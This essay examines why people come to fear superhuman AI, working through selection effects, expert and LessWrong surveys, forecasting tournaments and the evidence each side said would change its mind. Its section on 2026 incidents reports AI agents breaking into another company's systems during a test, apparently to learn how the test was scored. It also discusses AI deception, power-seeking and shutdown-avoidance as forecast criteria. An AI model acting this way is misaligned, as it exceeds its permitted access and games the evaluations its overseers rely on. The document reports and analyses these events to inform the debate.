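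One commenter in 2016 described CFAR's part in drawing people to the San Francisco Bay Area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk [existential risk]". The phrase fits all three explanations equally well. People might stay because the training had helped them see the danger, because they had heard the arguments, or because by then all their friends were working on the problem.

### Sceptics are selected too

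People who build AI have an incentive to believe it is safe, because their salaries and reputations depend on the work. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would also be less likely to take the job. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The average answer was 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

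Selection could explain both ends of that range, since few people would spend a career on a danger they considered overstated. If we discount rationalists' worry because of how their group formed, we should discount AI engineers' calm for the same reason.

Selection into the rationalist community also can't explain the worry of people who never joined it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, came to the subject from mainstream research. In 2023 both signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They may have absorbed some of the community's arguments secondhand, but their careers and friendships didn't come from the community.

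The example of Hinton and Bengio also fails to support the idea that training in reasoning produces the belief. Both had been distinguished scientists for decades before they raised the alarm, so they presumably already reasoned well. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has put the probability of catastrophe below 1 per cent, and Pinker, who has worked on rationality, is also a sceptic. A handful of famous people can't establish a rule in any case, and newspapers report when a celebrated scientist becomes frightened but not when a scientist's views stay the same.

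### People who needed no training

The LessWrong reader who was convinced by a short story about postage stamps is one of several people who say the argument needs no special preparation. He reported that some people he considered far from clever grasped it at once. He had reacted the same way when he first heard about global warming, overpopulation, asteroids and many other subjects, each time after a few simple facts. He guessed that people like him are unusually immune to peer pressure and may enjoy being contrary for its own sake. He suggested that it might be better to find existing "correct contrarians" than to make them out of ordinary people.

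If he is right, temperament matters more than training or intelligence. Such a temperament would help people see a real danger that everyone else was ignoring, but it would also make them more prone to false alarms. His list includes overpopulation, and the worldwide famines that some writers in the 1960s predicted for the 1970s never came.

In 2023, Yudkowsky remarked on reports that ordinary people were the more receptive audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) mentions two polls consistent with those reports. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 students polled by the Harvard Undergraduate Association agreed with the same statement.

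The polls were a year apart, and neither measured how well anyone reasoned, so they can't show that education makes people calmer. They do make it hard to argue that people need unusual intellectual training to take the danger seriously. But agreeing with that sentence commits a person only to the weakest meaning of "dangerous", so training could still affect whether someone thinks catastrophe is likely.

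### Whether knowing the arguments goes with worry

If the arguments produce the worry, people who know them should be more worried than people who don't. Field tested this by asking experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

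Many of them didn't know the concept on which much of the argument for catastrophe depends. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract describes the 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the term at all, which is wrong by the paper's own figures.)

People who knew the term better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity with the term statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

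Some of the other differences look larger. Field asked respondents about the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but the people who know the vocabulary best are those whose job is AI safety, and they had presumably become worried before they took the job. They made up only about 9 per cent of the sample, yet they could account for most of the correlation. On the question about overstated risks, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else, and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) was 1.19. Suppose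 they also scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, and that its standard deviation was 1.3. Those last two figures are guesses. The correlation would then be:

−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.7 × 2) / (1.19 × 1.3) ≈ −0.18

That would be the result even if knowing the term had no effect on worry among either the safety researchers or the rest.

A sceptic could also reverse Field's inference and argue that alarm may come from unfamiliarity with how AI works, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the machine-learning terms. That argument relies on the same kind of correlation and has the same weakness.

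Knowing a term is also an imperfect sign of having met the idea. Just over half the respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the name of the theory that predicts this. Worry also comes in degrees. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they thought the danger deserved attention but was smaller than the pessimists claim.

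Field's questionnaire included a small experiment too, and this is better evidence about causes, because chance decided who read what. Each respondent read one of four short passages:

- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell
- a warning about several new technologies by Bill Joy, a computer scientist
- a vivid forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
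- a news article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction or AGI

Readers rated the same statements before and after reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and passages with very different messages had similar effects.

This counts against the idea that a few pages of argument are enough to change an expert's mind. It is weak evidence against smaller effects, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If Field had compared only the groups' answers afterwards, the comparison would have had a good chance of detecting only differences of about a full point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing how much each person's answers changed is more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, while people who become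 worried about AI have often spent months on the subject.

Some respondents rejected what they read for reasons that a teacher of rationality might approve of. One objected to an author's projection of a trend into the future, writing, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The objection is too sweeping, since some trends do continue, but it shows how a habit of checking arguments can lead people to reject a conclusion as easily as accept it.

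### An evening at Harvard

Longer exposure to the arguments had a clearer effect. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments Kestin had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares surveyed them before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

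The survey asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer was 40 to 60 per cent before the event and 60 to 80 per cent afterwards, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. That makes the change look bigger than it was, since about 61 per cent of the audience picked the same range both times and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

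The people who had known least about the subject moved most:

| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect if the arguments caused the change, because someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to revise their estimate when they hear it again. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, but only two of the ten lowered it, so the fall in that row could easily be due to chance.

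Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the danger were no more worried than people who had heard a little. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the arguments cause the worry. If hearing the arguments raises people's estimates and the effect lasts, those who had heard more should have started with higher estimates.

Selection may explain why they didn't. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. People who already knew the debate might come to hear Soares whatever they thought of him, but people who knew little about it might come only if the subject frightened them. If so, the newcomers in the audience would be more worried than most people who know little about AI. The audience was unusual even before the event, when its median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though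 that question did not ask the researchers to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject and answered the same questions. They therefore can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of a persuasive speaker, a sympathetic crowd or people's guesses about which answer the organisers wanted. Soares co-wrote both the study and the book. The poll's anonymity reduces the pressure to please him but can't remove it. The organisers asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand, and an hour of discussion could have changed what they thought "expert" meant. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

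The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up, and the ratio compares the probability of that split if 83 per cent of changes go up with its probability if half do. This is strong evidence that the audience became more worried, but it is not evidence about why they did or whether AI is dangerous.

Kestin and Soares also point out that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive sales pitch also makes people more confident. A better check is the rule that people shouldn't be able to predict which way their own estimates will move on average. None of the 15 relative newcomers lowered their estimates. That doesn't prove they made a mistake, because they all heard the same talk, and it may have been better than they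 expected. But if newcomers became more worried after almost every talk of this kind, they would be failing to allow in advance for the fact that someone who has written a book about doom will have some good arguments for it.

### What LessWrong's readers report

Neither of these studies measured training in reasoning. The nearest thing to evidence about that is the census that LessWrong's readers have completed in most years since 2009.

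*2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 of them. In the comments, one reader analysed the answers of 822 people by combining three signs of attachment to the community: how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, and their karma, the points that users give one another for good posts and comments. People with stronger ties thought it more likely that a catastrophe would kill over 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, and more often named "unfriendly AI" as the most likely cause. Both patterns held when the reader left out time in the community.

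We should expect this if studying rationality makes people worry about AI. But people with stronger ties also had more confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, were less likely to believe in God, and were less likely to prefer monogamy. Better reasoning could arguably explain the first two differences, but it is harder to see how it would explain the third. Non-monogamy looks more like a custom that people pick up from a group, or one that makes them feel at home there. Worry about AI could spread in the same way.

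The pattern could also appear if nobody's views changed. Suppose 100 people start reading the Sequences and 10 of them are already worried about AI. Each year half of the calm readers lose interest, but only a fifth of the worried ones do, because the subject matters more to them. After three years about five worried readers and eleven calm ones are left, so the worried share has risen from 10 per cent to 31 per cent. A census would then show that people who had read more were more worried.

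Most of the community's keenest readers did not name Yudkowsky's main fear, unfriendly AI, as the most likely catastrophe. *2012 Survey Results* reports that 160 of 1,195 people chose it as the disaster most likely to kill over 90 per cent of humanity by 2100, placing it third behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse. The survey also found that 509 people had read about three-quarters of the Sequences or more. Even if all 160 were among those 509, at least 349 keen readers, or 69 per cent, didn't name AI. They could still have thought AI dangerous while ranking a pandemic higher, so the result is evidence against only the strongest form of the causal claim, that the training reliably makes AI a person's greatest fear.

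The causal claim also assumes that the training improves people's reasoning, and the censuses show little sign that it does. In 2012 readers guessed the year Thomas Bayes was born and said how sure they were that their guess was within 20 years. Those who were about 50 per cent sure were right 17 per cent of the time, which *2012 Survey Results* calls "atrocious". About 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma did no better. A single question is a poor test, though, because the same false assumption can mislead everyone. On a similar question about Isaac Newton the year before, readers who were more than 50 per cent sure were well calibrated.

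The organiser of a later census tried again with about half a dozen questions from 2023. Eighty people answered them all, with an average Brier score of 0.213 (lower is better). The 35 who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read nearly all of them. A test with so few people and questions would not detect a modest benefit from reading them.

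The same organiser found that 12 of the 14 people who had attended a full CFAR workshop said they felt comfortable with calibration, compared with about half of those who had never attended one. A commenter asked whether the workshops had increased people's comfort or attracted people who were already comfortable. The organiser agreed that the figures couldn't show which.

No census report since 2011 seems to compare readers' views of AI risk with how much of the Sequences they have read, although the organisers have published many of the raw answers. CFAR does not appear to have published what workshop participants believed about AI before attending and some months afterwards.

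There also seems to be no published survey that compares people's estimates of AI risk with their scores on standard tests of reasoning. Such a survey could use existing tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection (the ability to resist an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong), or questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to look for evidence against one's own views). The closest substitute is forecasting accuracy, which has shown no clear link with beliefs about AI risk.

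### The missing experiment

Surveys of that kind would be cheap and useful, but they would have the same problem as the census. People who score well on such tests may also have more education or be more likely to work with computers, and either could affect what they think about AI. About a third of the LessWrong readers who took the 2011 census were computer scientists.

An experiment could avoid this by assigning the training at random. Researchers would recruit people who had never studied rationality and give half of them a course in probability, calibration and cognitive bias. The course would not mention AI, and the teachers would have no known views on it. The other half would take an equally long course in something unrelated, such as public speaking, so that both groups got the same attention. Several months later, everyone would estimate the probability of each catastrophe on a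 list, with AI somewhere in the middle. If the trained group gave higher estimates for asteroids and pandemics as well as AI, the course would probably have changed how people think about disasters in general. The researchers would also have to check that the course had improved people's reasoning, because otherwise they would learn nothing about the effects of better reasoning.

The number of people they would need depends on how widely estimates vary. Probabilities of catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds, so it makes sense to compare them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same amount, as Bayes' rule does. A rise of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which would take someone from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. Assume that estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. If the middle of the range was 5 per cent, about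 two-thirds of people would then fall between 0.7 and 28 per cent. The number needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 250

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of 0.5. Answers of exactly zero would have to be handled separately, because zero has no logarithm.

An experiment with 500 people, 250 in each group, is well within the means of a university or a large foundation. Asking for people's estimates before the course as well as after it would reduce the number needed to about 130 in each group, if the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7. Teaching people together would increase the number needed, because classmates influence one another. If 5 per cent of the variation in estimates came from which class people were in, classes of 25 would raise the number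 in each group from 250 to about 550. CFAR has had about 1,900 guests at its longer programmes in its history, so it could not easily run the experiment alone. A forecasting tournament that randomly chose which volunteers to train could add a question about AI at almost no cost.

Even a clear negative result would leave one version of the causal claim standing. Yudkowsky's original claim was only that rationality helps people to see the case for causes like his. On that account, a course that never mentioned AI might change nothing until its graduates came across the arguments. Testing that would take four groups, some of whom would also read or hear a good case for worrying about AI:

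| What people receive | If the course causes worry | If the arguments cause worry | If the course helps people to see the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No change | No change | No change |
| Course only | More worried | No change | No change |
| Arguments only | No change | More worried | Slightly more worried |
| Both | More worried | More worried | Much more worried |

If selection explained the whole pattern, none of the four groups would change their beliefs about whether superhuman AI is dangerous. Comparing the effect of the arguments on trained and untrained people takes four times as many participants as measuring the effect of the course alone. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group, or 2,000 in all, to detect a difference of 0.5 in log-odds.

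Researchers would also need to know whether the training had made people better judges of arguments or merely more willing to follow them. They could test this by giving some participants a case for a danger that experts know to be imaginary, as polished as the case for AI danger, and telling them the truth afterwards. If the course improved people's judgement, it should make them less easily worried by the false case. If it made them more worried by both, it would have taught them to take ideas seriously before they could tell which ideas deserved it, the order of learning that Scott Alexander warned against.

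## What evidence about AI would change minds, and what has come in since 2022

An experiment on students could show why people come to believe that superhuman AI is dangerous, but finding out whether they are right takes evidence about AI itself. Some of that evidence has come in since the 2022 tournament, because the tournament's short-run questions have begun to resolve and AI agents have started to misbehave outside the laboratory.

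### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions on biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading long passages.

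| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, although these results surprised them too. Anyone who had given the Olympiad result even odds would have beaten both groups.

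Suppose an observer has no idea which group is the better guide to AI and gives each an even chance. If the Olympiad result is all they see, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the ratio of the two forecasts:

1 × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 3.7

Odds of 3.7 to 1 mean a 79 per cent chance that the experts are the better guide. The other three results also favour the experts, and multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, or a chance of more than 98 per cent.

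That second calculation is wrong because the four results are not independent, so the observer would be counting much the same evidence four times. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who failed to foresee this was likely to get all four questions wrong.

Even the move to 79 per cent looks too large given the results on the other questions. Over all 38, the two groups were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the experts were more accurate on AI, they must have been less accurate on other questions.

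The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, though both were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts on AI and experts on climate are mostly different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. So the AI results may show that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their subject, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

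Someone who cares only about AI could reasonably give the AI questions more weight. I would still put the experts ahead on the speed of AI progress. But the tournament's main dispute was about danger, and the institute found a correlation close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of each long-run risk. A person can correctly predict how fast language models will improve and still be wrong about whether people can control them.

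The results also give reason to doubt how much skill anyone showed. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

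### What each side said would move it

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress need not make them more worried, because many of them never thought progress was the main question. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this more directly in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk, and asked each to name events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

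Eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven concerned experts then judged a selection of the questions, much as participants in the 2023 debate had judged its cruxes. All eight superforecasters had taken part in that debate, and the experts came from its list of candidates, so the results are not independent of it.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction its answer could be expected to remove. A question scores well if the event would change the person's mind and has a fair chance of happening. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and the chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030 at 0.5 per cent, but would raise the first estimate to 10 per cent if the second event happened. Half of this person's total risk (0.5 per cent times 10 per cent, or 0.05 per cent)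 therefore came from the scenario in which it did. The answer to this question could be expected to remove a quarter of their uncertainty, which is a very high score for one question.

The next table gives the average answers to several of the questions. "Factor" is the number by which the event would multiply a person's estimate of the risk. The average initial estimate was 0.25 per cent among the superforecasters and 16.8 per cent among the experts.

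| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Factor | Experts: chance | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or work by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that has sought power by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds badly | 6% | 23 | not asked | not asked |
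| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 60% | 1.4 |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

The two largest factors depend heavily on single answers. In the first case, the superforecaster in the example above would multiply their estimate by 100, while the other seven would on average barely change theirs. At most six experts answered any one question, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. So the table is better read as a list of what these people found relevant than as a measurement.

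The superforecasters mostly wanted to see AI do serious harm before raising their estimates of the risk. On average, AI matching human intelligence would not change their estimate at all, so a gold medal in mathematics was unlikely to change it. The experts cared more about whether anyone had learned to align very capable systems. If 2070 arrived without an aligned AGI, the experts would raise their estimates and the superforecasters would lower theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind.

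In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four events. Three are in the table: the mass exclusion, the power-seeking and the million deaths. The fourth was a panel of biologists concluding that people would probably be able to make, at fairly low cost, a pathogen capable of causing human extinction. If all four events happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise from 0.94 per cent to about 10 per cent, still below the experts' initial estimate. If none happened, the superforecasters' estimate would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

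### The incidents of 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents of their own, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

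The table's question about deception can probably already be answered "yes", because its conditions are loose. They are met if a leading company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if the behaviour did no damage. They are also met if an official inquiry concludes that a system "may have acted" deceptively after doing something unintended. Passive concealment counts as deception.

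The experts had given this event a 66 per cent chance and the superforecasters 32 per cent. Because the experts thought it about twice as likely, its occurrence is modest evidence that they were better at forecasting how AI systems behave. If the superforecasters meant what they said in 2023, it should also have roughly tripled their estimates of the chance of extinction. But they may have been imagining something more serious than the wording required, in which case they could fairly decline to raise those estimates.

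The question about power-seeking matches the incident at Hugging Face more closely. It lists hacking by an AI system acting on its own, which seems to have happened. For a "yes", the developers must also have tried to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million. It is debatable whether stopping a group of agents meets that condition when the company keeps the underlying model. The superforecasters had given a "yes" a 38 per cent chance by 2050, so even a partial one in 2026 is earlier than they expected.

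AI systems have not shut 5 per cent of a democracy's citizens out of an election or frozen the savings of 1 per cent of a country's people for a year, two of the ways the first event in the table could occur. Nor has AI killed a million people. These events would have done the most to change some sceptics' minds.

METR and similar organisations do not seem to have found that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Whether they would find this was the question that did most to bring the two sides of the 2023 debate together. It may be hard to decide whether AI has met this standard. A LessWrong commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the debate noticed that one proposed criterion was far more demanding than the others. It required a system that could infiltrate secure private computing clusters while operating in a decentralised way, which the commenter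 thought would take a team of human engineers. Hundreds of agents breaking into a company together makes that criterion look less remote than it did in 2024, but getting into a company's systems is easier than running copies of a large model there unnoticed.

Progress in alignment is harder to judge. The concerned group in 2023 would have become much calmer if experts it trusted had accepted a theoretical solution, and there is no sign that they have. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, which suggests that he does not consider the problem solved. insider.gr also quotes Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, as noting that OpenAI describes its newest model as safer than earlier ones, although it may be less transparent. If it is less transparent, its good behaviour is weaker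 evidence of alignment, because researchers have fewer ways to check why it behaves well.

### Two readings of the same incidents

People who were already worried can say that instrumental convergence predicted this, since agents that break into a company to learn how a test is scored are seeking access nobody meant them to have, if only on a small scale. The incident also counts against Thorstad's suggestion that larger models will make fewer such mistakes. These agents were far more capable than the one that put a bucket over its head, but they still pursued the score in a way their developers had not intended.

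Sceptics can answer that people found the problem, investigated it and published the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he was open to slowing down. The superforecasters had predicted roughly this, that people would notice dangerous behaviour and respond to it. The damage was also far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's premise about high-impact failures.

Both readings are accurate, but they bear on different premises. The incidents support the claim that capable systems will sometimes seek power in unintended ways. They hardly test the disempowerment premise, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most. To take invented figures, suppose a sceptic would have given a 99 per cent chance that people would contain a break-in like this one, and a pessimist 95 per cent. Containment is then only 1.04 times as probable on the sceptic's view as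 on the pessimist's, so it is weak evidence for the sceptic. The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence, since almost nobody on either side expected one by 2026.

The incidents count against one part of the most pessimistic view. Soares expected few useful warnings, but the break-in was one, and it changed what the heads of two leading companies said in public. He could reply that the agents did no great damage, so this is not the kind of warning he meant, or that it is easy to talk about slowing down. The second reply would be weaker if companies and governments followed the talk with lasting limits.

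### The newest estimates of the risk

The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about catastrophe, defined as in 2022 as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

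| AI causes a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In 2022 the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, without assuming any particular rate of progress. The new figure is lower even in the rapid scenario. The drop may partly reflect who was asked, because the two panels contain different people and many of the 2022 experts had ties to effective altruism. Still, the figures don't suggest that experts had come to see catastrophe as more likely by the middle of 2026.

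The institute's summary does not include the superforecasters' answers to this question, but it does show that most of them expect AI to cause a much smaller disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the median expert and 35 per cent for the public. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if this happened at all, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 to 18 per cent by then.

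Another survey has a more alarming headline but a similar threshold for catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to each have at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, all of which are far less severe than human extinction. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. That is consistent with the other panel's figure only if the risks overlap heavily, or if most of the expected damage is to democracy and privacy.

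The figures on extinction are older. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, a quarter gave 1 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. One of Hanania's readers warns that some of the optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, in which case their low estimates are no argument against restricting it. The panel's answers make this plausible, since the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

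AI programs now make such forecasts too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of many sizes. They put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that such programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse. Nobody has shown that they can reliably forecast unprecedented events decades away.

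Harford sees an advantage in asking about smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn from them about larger ones. Scientists do this with asteroids. It would work for AI if small and large disasters had the same causes. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that they do, since a system able to take control would have good reason not to cause small disasters first.

### Whether the sceptics have moved

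A few sceptics have changed their minds considerably. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one of the seven superforecasters in the conditional trees study raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and another from 1 to 4.2 per cent. The other five did not change their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the two were responding to events or to thinking through so many scenarios.

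Superforecasters have also come to expect more from AI. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did, though the definition was different.

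The superforecasters have become more impressed by AI without becoming pessimistic about it. About 70 per cent of them expected its effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of the experts and 42 per cent of the public. The sceptics have moved most of the way to their opponents' position on the speed of progress, but the two sides still disagree about what happens afterwards.

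These surveys closed before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so they don't capture the panel's reaction to it. Several well-known sceptics have spoken since the disclosure, and none has changed position. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, told the Irish Times (*If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the pessimists. But she takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that everyone is guessing.

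In the autumn, Narayanan and Kapoor republished their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote that the current estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They object to the method used to produce the estimates, so an incident could not refute their argument. Narayanan nevertheless advises the institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

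Steven Pinker also still disputes the danger. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, and that any system's knowledge is limited by what it can learn through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if this continues, AI will eventually pass human ability. He also accuses Pinker of having doubted at every stage since 2019 that AI would get much better. If this critic's account is fair, Pinker made the same mistake as the superforecasters did about mathematics by underestimating what AI can do.

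### What 2030 could settle

The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, along with several from the later studies. Some test which group forecasts AI better, and others are about events that people have said would change their estimate of the danger.

| Question for 2030 | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | Strong evidence for the experts as forecasters | Almost no evidence either way |
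| Does AI match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work? | The median expert puts catastrophe by 2100 at 10% | About 2%, if AI is only a capable assistant |
| Has AI shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life? | Experts nearly double their estimates, and most superforecasters hardly move | Both groups become somewhat calmer |
| Has revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, at least doubled every two years? | Superforecasters multiply their estimates by 2.5, and experts by 1.2 | Both groups become somewhat calmer |
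| Has METR or a similar body found that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | The median sceptic goes from 0.1% to 1% | The two sides move closer, mainly because the pessimists become calmer |

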